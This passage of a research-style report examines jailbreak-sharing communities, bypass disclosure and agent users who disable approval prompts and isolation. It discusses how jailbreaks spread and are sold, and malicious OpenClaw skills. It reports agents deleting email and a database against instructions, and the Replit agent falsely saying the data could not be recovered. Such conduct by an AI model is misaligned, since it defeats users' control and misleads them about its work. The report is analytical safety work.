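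Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% appeared on websites. A family of jailbreaks typically reached the websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that the delay was deliberate, because members had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. That request is an injunctive norm that protects the workaround.

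Users can find jailbreak prompts in collections without following any of these discussions. On JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023, logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed, and the site listed the prompts with the highest net votes near the top, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). A newcomer could start there without understanding how any of the prompts worked. But the totals were cumulative. If a prompt collected 1,000 votes before the developer blocked it, and 300 users then voted against it, its net score of 700 would still rank it above a newer, working prompt with 200. As with an old forum post about FSD, readers can't tell from a vote total which version of the software it applies to.

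### Bans, private servers and falling success rates

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, and Reddit then banned it (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interfering with the normal use of Reddit. One user complained that the community had received no warning.

Around the same time, X announced new terms of service, effective January 15, 2026, that forbid jailbreaking intended to override safety controls. The reported wording covers jailbreaking itself but does not clearly cover posts about it. PiunikaWeb saw signs that the major platforms were coordinating but offered no evidence that they had consulted one another. It also reported that former Reddit members were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It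 gave no figures, and the ban may have led many casual readers to lose interest.

A ban makes jailbreaks harder to come across by accident, but the members who care most can join a private server, where developers and researchers have more trouble following them. Discord was already important before the Reddit ban. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and found that 42.9% of them appeared first on Discord. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. People use X mainly for promotion, although the researcher behind this account called that part more subjective than data-based.

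Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, so an advertisement for a jailbreak is not evidence that it works. *Flash Report*, from the security company ZeroFox, describes discussions on Telegram and the dark web of "alleged" jailbreaks, including some for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released on June 9, 2026.

Many shared prompts evidently do not work. *PrompTrend* tested jailbreaks from different platforms on commercial models, and those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Two years earlier, Shen and colleagues had tested 55 prompts from the largest prompt families on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and these succeeded 68.5% of the time on average. The studies used different prompts and questions, so the gap is only a rough sign that models have become harder to jailbreak. Davies (2025) gives more direct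 evidence in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute could still jailbreak every leading model, but for some the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

A 2.8% success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because people can try many prompts from a shared collection. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 prompts would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.972⁵⁰) of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, since prompts in the same family tend to fail together. Stronger safeguards also make each working jailbreak more valuable to share. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and posts it, a thousand readers can use it without doing that work, including many who would never have found one themselves.

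### Why people write and share jailbreaks

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who deliberately made chatbots misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, starting with those most active in online discussions. Participants ranged from senior scientists to someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

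Most of these jailbreakers did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Others were curious about what the models could do, and one described getting absorbed for an hour or two in something he hadn't meant to try. Some wanted an audience, and one had reached about 100,000 people by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer. Professional testers did it for a living, and at least one amateur hoped someone would hire him.

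Many participants were also worried about AI. One wanted to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control, and that models "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. His posts could reduce overtrust by showing readers that refusals are easy to get around. Programmers who saw that hidden instructions could hijack a chatbot might decide not to build certain products.

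Some participants objected to what developers chose to block. One thought that preventing offensive language mattered for customer service but doubted that it mattered much otherwise. The researchers' initial list of themes also included "censorship" and "unwanted safety", though they did not explore either in detail. Users do have reason to complain about refusals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company deliberately set the model's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and expected this to frustrate people. Such safeguards can block a programmer's ordinary debugging request, much as a Tesla can remind a driver to hold the wheel when both hands are already on it.

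The interviews provide little information about people who mean harm. Inie and colleagues defined the activity they studied as non-malicious, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, where such people are easier to find. They argue that newcomers value the social connections and shared identity that come with learning to hack as much as the knowledge. If so, a chatbot that explains hacking replaces only part of what a forum offers them.

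The prevailing norm among the 28 interviewees favoured publishing jailbreaks. Only one had ever received negative feedback for sharing them online, a single complaint that he was popularising the practice. By contrast, the Tesla owner who posted a picture of his steering-wheel weight drew immediate objections. One difference is who seems likely to be harmed. Other owners feared that weights would lead to more reminders for everyone, whereas one interviewee asked who would care if a private chatbot said something rude to the only person reading it, though he did see a problem when the output reached other people.

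The jailbreakers of 2022 were also few. One participant thought at most a dozen people were active on Twitter, playing with each other's ideas as in improvised comedy. Their motives may have differed from those of the 229,000 people who later joined the Reddit forum, many of whom perhaps just wanted a prompt that worked.

### Whether a refusal hides a better answer

Participants in a study by Inie and colleagues often described the model as a fortress and talked about getting around its walls or guard. One mentioned an "ethics layer" that developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had baked it in. Anyone who pictures a safeguard as a wall may assume that a more capable or more honest model is behind it. The researchers did not ask how many people believed this, and some jailbreakers are sceptical of the models. One liked to call prompts spells because it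 reminded him that he didn't understand what he was doing and kept him from believing his own hype.

The belief is partly right about capability. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and only selected partners can use Mythos 5. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8.

However, getting past the safeguard does not necessarily give access to a hidden capability. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic then tested less capable models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it gave a reasonable explanation, which was that it had set the safeguards to block some harmless work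 as a precaution and the bypass reached only that work. Someone who gets an answer this way may believe he has unlocked a secret when another chatbot would have given him the same answer on request.

An answer isn't more truthful because the model first refused to give it. The two most widespread jailbreak families in the data Shen and colleagues collected included prompts that told the model to make something up if it didn't know the answer. A user of such a prompt may take the reply for what the model "really thinks", even though the prompt asked for invention. Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply answered the question instead of refusing or talking around it. A confident false answer can therefore count as a success, as it probably can in many votes on JailbreakChat.

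In their tests, the models answered questions on some topics, such as political lobbying, more often when the researchers asked directly than when they added a jailbreak. A user who always starts with the jailbreak would not see this and could give the jailbreak too much credit.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately models answer questions after being jailbroken. Because answers to dangerous questions are hard to mark, they set up models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight jailbreak methods to make them answer. Accuracy consistently fell, by as much as 92% in mathematics. The loss varied between methods and may differ for dangerous topics or newer models, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that a jailbreak brings out a more truthful model.

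A loss of accuracy matters most when users don't expect it. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of medical questions right when it answers normally, but only 60% when a jailbreak forces it to answer. A user who expects the usual accuracy trusts the answer too much by 0.3 (T = 0.9, C = 0.6). She may not notice the difference if both kinds of answer sound equally confident, and forum members who tell her that the prompt "works" will not correct her.

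### The argument over public sharing

Jailbreakers who publish their methods argue that developers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. Some evidence suggests that publication helps. Inie and colleagues report that developers came to draw on early enthusiasts' public collections, and one professional tester described going back to doing what "every Twitter user" had been doing for months. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time. The oldest large family of prompts had stopped spreading a month earlier, perhaps because OpenAI kept blocking them.

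But a developer can block a published prompt without removing the weakness behind it. Shen and colleagues found that, after the update, small changes to the most effective prompts raised the prompts' success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. A few persistent community members could have made such changes in an afternoon.

Developers can sometimes fix a jailbreak that hasn't been published. Anthropic learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass after the US government became aware of their report. By the end of June it had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also led to more refusals of harmless requests. But Amazon is a large company, and the government had restricted access to the model because of the report, so Anthropic had strong reasons to act quickly.

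An ordinary researcher who reports a jailbreak to a developer may get no response. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model would give detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some developers run bounty programmes, but many jailbreakers post on X instead because they do not want to sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave sympathise with them but consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. Gleave leads an organisation that tests models for developers, so he has professional experience of the problem and perhaps an interest in how developers solve it.

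The argument against publishing jailbreaks is that it lets unskilled people misuse models. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 participants in which people without specialist training jailbroke chatbots, though those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in two of four leading models.

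One of the 28 interviewees saw a small example of the harm this can do. Someone showed him a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and he explained how to hijack it but didn't try it himself. The other person did, and the site began producing pictures of people with their heads cut off. His explanation exposed a real flaw, but it also taught someone who apparently hadn't known about the flaw how to exploit it.

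In a far more serious case, 27 former members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Juelich that they had used several mainstream chatbots to help design explosives, troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The Decoder reports that ISIS representatives trained commanders to bypass safety filters, and that the group gathered its best people in a room for demonstrations on a big screen. The commanders needed no technical background and learned from teachers they knew. Neither report traces the methods to a public forum, so closing forums might not have prevented their use.

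The same interviews suggest that people who can get past a safeguard may still trust the answers too much. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and only eight made the jump. It is unclear whether the AI gave bad advice or whether the fighters would have tried the jumps without it.

Hughes and colleagues found that AI had worsened ordinary cybercrime less than many people feared. Low-skilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs. The researchers also saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm, which suggests that published jailbreaks had not made refusals pointless. But their paper appeared in March 2026, three months before Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and jailbreaks become more dangerous as models improve.

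Whether a public post reduces misuse depends on how many people it reaches and how much faster it leads to a fix. Suppose a private group misuses a jailbreak 10 times a day and the developer would take 100 days to discover it, for a total of 1,000 cases. A public post that raises misuse to 200 cases a day reduces the total only if the developer fixes the flaw in less than five days. The total hardly matters for a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, because each case does so little harm. For a prompt that helps with weapons, reporting it privately to the developer is better than posting it or keeping it within the group, provided the developer reads the report and acts on it.

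This reasoning holds only if the developer can fix the model everywhere at once. It can do so when people use the model through the company's website or app, but not when they run a downloaded copy. Davies reports that downloadable models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A published jailbreak for a downloadable model can keep working as long as people keep the old copies.

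## How agent hobbyists come to drop approval and isolation

Someone who runs an AI agent at home can usually turn off its safeguards in the settings, whereas jailbreakers have to outwit a chatbot's developer. The agent can then work while its owner sleeps, which is much of its appeal. The two safeguards hobbyists mostly give up are the approval prompt and isolation, which means running the agent where it can reach only some of its owner's files, accounts and network.

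### What each safeguard prevents

A user who reads an approval prompt can stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder, but the prompt is little help to someone who can't tell what the command it shows will do.

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do even when nobody is watching it. An agent on a spare computer, or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), can still delete everything it finds, but it won't find files kept elsewhere, such as family photos. Isolation can also prevent data theft. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can use hidden instructions to make an agent with all three send out the private data. Removing any one of them blocks that attack.

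Running an agent on a separate machine doesn't protect an account that the agent can log in to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Her instruction was only a request to the model, which failed to follow it. An approval prompt, in the sense used here, comes from the software around the model, which holds the action back until a person answers.

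Isolation also takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. James Wilson, a technology journalist quoted by Krebs on Security, wouldn't run such an agent without a virtual machine and strict firewall rules, but he thinks, without giving figures, that "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop".

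### From "vibe coding" to OpenClaw

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described accepting all of the AI's changes without reading them, and thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. People soon used the term for more serious work too. Like "nag" among Tesla owners, it makes a safeguard seem unimportant, in this case by treating not reading the changes as a style of programming.

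Many vibe coders do check their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which they repeatedly inspected the code, tested the application and edited the code by hand. But testing whether an application works doesn't show who else can open it. In November 2026, researchers found 35,578 applications built with the chatbot Grok that anyone could open without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Some owners presumably wanted their applications to be public, but other applications exposed internal company data.

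Coding agents also destroyed data in 2025. That July, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he had told it not to change anything. The agent told him he couldn't recover the data, but he did. The same month, a user of Google's Gemini command-line agent reported that the agent had lost his files after misreading the result of a failed command. Lemkin's ban on changes, like Yue's instruction, was only text the model was supposed to follow.

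These stories did not put people off. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw after building the prototype in an hour, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*. Its owner sends it requests through a chat app, and it can run commands, read files and control a browser with the owner's permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 people had starred the project on GitHub by May 2026, making it the site's sixth most-starred. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Steinberger warned that OpenClaw was "not meant for non-technical users".

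Enthusiasts described what their agents could do unattended. The security company Snyk, quoted by Krebs on Security, mentions developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and engineers whose agents fixed code while they were away from their desks. These stories impress people because nobody was approving each step. A user who read and approved 200 prompts in an afternoon may have done equally good work, but would have a less impressive story to tell.

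The best-known demonstration was Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, and its creator boasted that he hadn't written any of its code. But TechTarget reported that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found that some posts came from bots whose owners were promoting their own products. Newcomers who took Moltbook as a sign of what unsupervised agents could do couldn't easily tell which posts a person had prompted.

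Tutorial makers have a reason to leave out isolation, since every extra step makes the video longer and gives viewers another chance to get stuck. Nobody seems to have counted how many tutorials include it. OpenClaw's developers made a similar choice in version 2.0, released in August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), this version postpones the more complex settings so that new users can start talking to their agent sooner, and its new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. Beginners who follow the shortest route therefore start without the sandbox.

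### Why people stop reading the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence from a coding study of 1,053 professional testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

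The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a hobbyist would. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with an automated check. But Salerno and colleagues cite another experiment with a similar result, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the ones that went beyond what the agent should have done.

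If people rarely catch a dangerous command, they lose little by turning the prompts off, provided they keep the agent isolated. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, q the chance that the user catches it at the prompt, and r the chance that isolation contains the damage. If the two safeguards work independently, the expected number of harmful actions that get past both in n actions is

np(1 − q)(1 − r).

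Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A user who has no isolation but catches 13.6% of the harmful actions at approval prompts suffers 8.6 of them on average. A user who has turned prompts off but has isolation that contains 80% of the damage suffers the equivalent of two. A user with neither safeguard suffers all ten. The 80% is an assumption, and it would be much lower for an agent with access to its owner's email.

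Most users see few failures that would make them reconsider. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so users can often undo a mistake and forget it. After hundreds of uneventful approvals, approving another action seems pointless, and the normalisation of deviance described earlier can begin.

By the summer of 2026, many people had gone beyond approving requests carelessly and had turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a command. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that people examine requests less closely under time pressure and when they trust the agent. They warn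 that developers of agents should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A "don't ask again" button does this, because a single click by a tired user can create a rule that lasts for months.

### Permission settings in public code

Claude Code saves these rules in a settings file inside the project, and many of the files end up on GitHub. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of them. It found that 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking, 19.7% let it send code changes to GitHub, and 14.5% let it run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a rule that forbade anything.

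UpGuard probably overstated one of its warnings. It counted 29% of the files as dangerous because they allowed a file-search command that can also run other commands. But Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, noticed that a rule allowing this command doesn't cover its dangerous uses, according to Claude Code's documentation. They had made the same mistake and removed 62 findings from their own results. They checked the documentation in September 2026, so it may not describe the version that UpGuard's developers were using in January.

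Kapner and colleagues found broad permission to run code in 2.5% of 2,660 public agent setups, far below UpGuard's figure for Python alone. The main reason is probably that most of those setups had no settings file in which to grant it. Among the 533 that had settings or similar components, the share was 12.6%. Neither this sample nor UpGuard's represents hobbyists in general, since both leave out anyone who keeps their settings private.

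Some users copy each other's configurations. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories, or project folders, and found that 10.1% of agent configurations were exact duplicates, after adjusting for GitHub's project-copying feature. Without that adjustment, about three-quarters of the matching pairs belonged to different organisations. But the study could confirm only 31 matches for permission rules, so it is weak evidence that people copy broad permissions. Most of what they copy may be harmless instructions about how to format code.

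Many of the settings files may be public by accident. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies, including 1,122 with at least one password or access key in a command that a user had approved. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a change to the file listed Claude as a co-author, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Apiiro concludes that the agent itself often publishes the file. A newcomer who finds one in an admired project could mistake a list of commands the owner no longer wanted to be asked about for the owner's recommended setup.

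### What changes with experience

The best data on how people's habits develop come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

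Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise their agents, but now do so by letting them work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and it would be a sensible way to supervise a reliable agent. But users interrupt for many reasons, most often to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't report how many. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file, and owners can't interrupt while they are asleep.

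The comparison doesn't show that the same people became more trusting. It covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to turn approval off from the beginning. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

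The study also shows that stories about agents working unattended all night describe a tiny fraction of what people do with them. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. In late September, that threshold was 25 minutes.

The longest turns grew steadily longer and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were gaining trust and attempting harder tasks, and that the product was improving. Users could also have been imitating what they saw online, but the study has no data on that. The trend partly reversed after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to their usual work.

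### The craze in China and the counts of exposed agents

OpenClaw became a craze in China in the spring of 2026, and people there spoke of "raising lobsters", after the software's lobster theme. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) relays press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built on OpenClaw. Such crowds and subsidies suggest that everyone is using the program and that the authorities approve. But on March 11 Chinese authorities restricted state enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, and bank employees had to declare any copies they already had.

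People who attend an installation event may go home with a working agent but little idea of what it can access. The press reports don't describe how the organisers configured the agents, so it's unclear whether the events spread unsafe settings or helped people avoid them.

Security companies have measured a different problem, the number of OpenClaw agents visible from the open internet. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but owners who want to reach it from elsewhere sometimes open it to everyone. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible agents rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* provide separate counts. Infosecurity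 Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's exact figure.

| Source of the count | Method | Date in 2026 | Visible agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Searched its internet scans for the title of OpenClaw's control page | January 31 | 21,639 |
| Cruz | Bitsight's observations over 13 days | January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | First 24 hours of its own scanning | February | 40,214 |
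| CyberDesserts | Searched Censys data for hosts identified as running OpenClaw | March 31 | 63,070 |

Censys found that most of the agents it could see still required an access token, so a visible agent isn't necessarily open to strangers. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured control page could let an outsider read months of private messages and every credential the agent used, and his quick search found hundreds of exposed servers. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of the agents it saw as vulnerable, mostly to attackers running their own commands on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 12,812 agents, about 32% of the 40,214, were vulnerable to this kind of attack. The totals were still changing as SecurityScorecard scanned, which may explain the difference.

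It is unclear whether owners became more careful. CyberDesserts compares its March count with a SecurityScorecard peak of 135,000 in February and attributes the fall of about 53% to security warnings, but the two figures come from different companies' scans. Of the two counts based on Censys data, the one from March is nearly three times the one from January, although those searches also differed.

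The counts are also a poor measure of isolation. In March about half of the visible agents were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A rented server is a separate machine, so many of these owners had kept the agent away from their home computers, even if they left its control page visible. An agent with full access to its owner's laptop doesn't appear in the counts if the owner keeps the default setting, so the scans can miss the people Wilson worries about.

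### Skills from other users

OpenClaw owners also share skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, for new tasks such as managing a calendar. Installing a skill takes more trust than following forum advice, because the agent carries out the instructions and the owner may never read them.

In late January 2026 the company Koi Security began to audit ClawHub, OpenClaw's main skill marketplace, and found a coordinated campaign to spread malicious skills. By February 5 another security team had traced at least 1,184 of them to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above real ones. This exploited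 the bandwagon heuristic described by Liao and Sundar, in which people trust what many others seem to have chosen.

ClawHub has since added automated scanning, as *SkillProbe* (2026) describes. But researchers disagree widely about how many skills are unsafe, mainly because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities, including accidental ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) separated critical findings from less serious ones. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and checked whether the ones scanners had flagged made sense as part of the software project they came from.

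| Source | What was examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, December 2025 | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | All skills on ClawHub | A critical finding | Up to 10.9% |
| ClawHub's scanners, reported by Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on ClawHub | Flagged as suspicious | 46.8% |
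| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged combinations of a skill and its project | Project still suspicious | 0.52% |

The 0.52% (15 cases out of 2,887) suggests that most alarms were false. For example, a skill that handles passwords looks alarming by itself but not as part of a password manager. However, the check works only if the skill belongs to a project on GitHub, and ClawHub hosts its skills itself. A thief who uploads a skill to ClawHub from a new account may have no project to check, so the figure doesn't show that only one flagged skill in 200 is malicious.

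Numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. CyberDesserts cites Snyk as finding a prompt-injection risk in 36% of all available skills. Holzbauer and colleagues describe what seems to be the same result, 36.82% of 3,984 skills, as minor security pitfalls such as passwords written into the code. Someone who read only the first version would think more than a third of skills exposed the agent to hijacking.

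Users don't install skills at random, so the share of unsafe listings doesn't measure a typical user's risk. Among the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh, *Exploring the Emerging Threats* found no evidence of malicious behaviour, though up to 9% had weaknesses an attacker could use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026, left out unused skills because they put nobody at risk.

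Genuine popularity can be a useful guide, but a recommendation can go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 skills. One of these had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A user could honestly recommend it, but if an attacker then took over the project, a reader could install something quite different a month later.

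### How much of this trust is earned

People who let agents run unattended have good arguments. The first is that the agents have improved a lot. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenClaw has improved too. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that an audit by the security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and that the developers fixed all those that needed action.

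Agents have also become harder to hijack, but the differences between them are large. In July 2026, in a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on several agents. With approval off and no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models at the time and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 200 times as often. Both companies have since released newer models, but a Claude user who honestly reports that running without approval prompts has been fine could still mislead a reader whose agent is easier to hijack.

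Some hobbyists protect themselves well without approving every step. One OpenClaw user said in an online discussion that he kept the agent on an old laptop, with no access to his personal accounts except a calendar of family appointments. If the agent makes a mistake, he might miss an appointment. He may supervise his agent less than Yue supervised hers and still have better calibrated trust. No survey seems to have measured how many owners isolate their agents this way.

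To tell earned trust from overtrust, researchers would need to know whether people relax supervision only where the agent is reliable or everywhere. A user with calibrated trust might let the agent edit files that have backups but still require approval for payments and deletions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between people explained much more of the variation in agents' independence than the type of work did, which may be a sign that people relax supervision everywhere. But the survey compared types of work, not individual actions, and it didn't measure how reliable each agent was.

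Better data would record, for each version of an agent and each kind of action, how often the action did harm, whether anyone had reviewed it, and whether the owner could undo it. Researchers could also repeat Anthropic's test in volunteers' own projects, using a harmless command made to look dangerous. For people who say they watch the agent and intervene, the most useful figure would be how often they interrupt it before it does damage. Following the same users through a failure and then an update would show whether they tighten their settings after the failure and loosen them only if the update makes the agent more reliable.

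Some of this is already possible. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the testing organisation METR analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 through a system that protects users' privacy. But a developer's records may not show whether an agent runs on a spare laptop or on a computer that holds the only copy of someone's tax returns. Researchers would have to ask owners where their agents run and what backups they have.

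## What developers can monitor

Developers can look for workarounds in what users publish and in their own product data. Public signals include forum posts, videos, marketplace listings and shared configuration files. Product data includes driver-monitoring warnings and suspensions, refusals followed by a rephrased request, and how often people let an agent act without approval.

A successful workaround can leave nothing suspicious in the product's records. When a plastic head fools a car's driver monitoring, the car gives no warning, but anyone could read the shopping pages and reviews for the heads. Public sources like these are better than product records for discovering that a workaround exists and why people want it. Developers can count cases more easily from product records, although many of the signals in them have innocent explanations.

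### What product signals mean

Tesla says in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of its owner's manual, that it will suspend FSD if it detects improper use. Owners can get a strike for looking away from the road or for covering the cabin camera, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*. Tesla would need to count these strikes separately to distinguish a moment's distraction from a deliberate workaround. Warnings are ambiguous too, since drivers in the month-long study by Mueller and colleagues already had a hand on the wheel when they got about half of their warnings.

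A chatbot user who rephrases a blocked question may be trying to jailbreak the model, or may just want an answer to a reasonable question. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a filter blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the filter in August 2026 to allow more harmless questions cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Many people who rephrased a biology question before then were probably students, or patients trying to understand a test result.

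Agent settings are easier to interpret because users choose them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that they read some prompts, although plans may need correcting more often than commands do.

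### From a report to a fix

NHTSA learned of 62 of the 80 FSD traffic violations from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from media accounts, according to Electrek (2026). Drivers have a reason to complain when their car runs a red light but are unlikely to tell a regulator that they use a steering-wheel weight, so developers have to look for workarounds where users discuss them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The firms also look for stolen access keys, especially those of customers exempt from some safeguards.

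It helps if developers record the date, software version and settings as each report arrives. CBT News reported that when NHTSA asked Tesla for data on traffic violations, the company said it needed more time to review thousands of records by hand.

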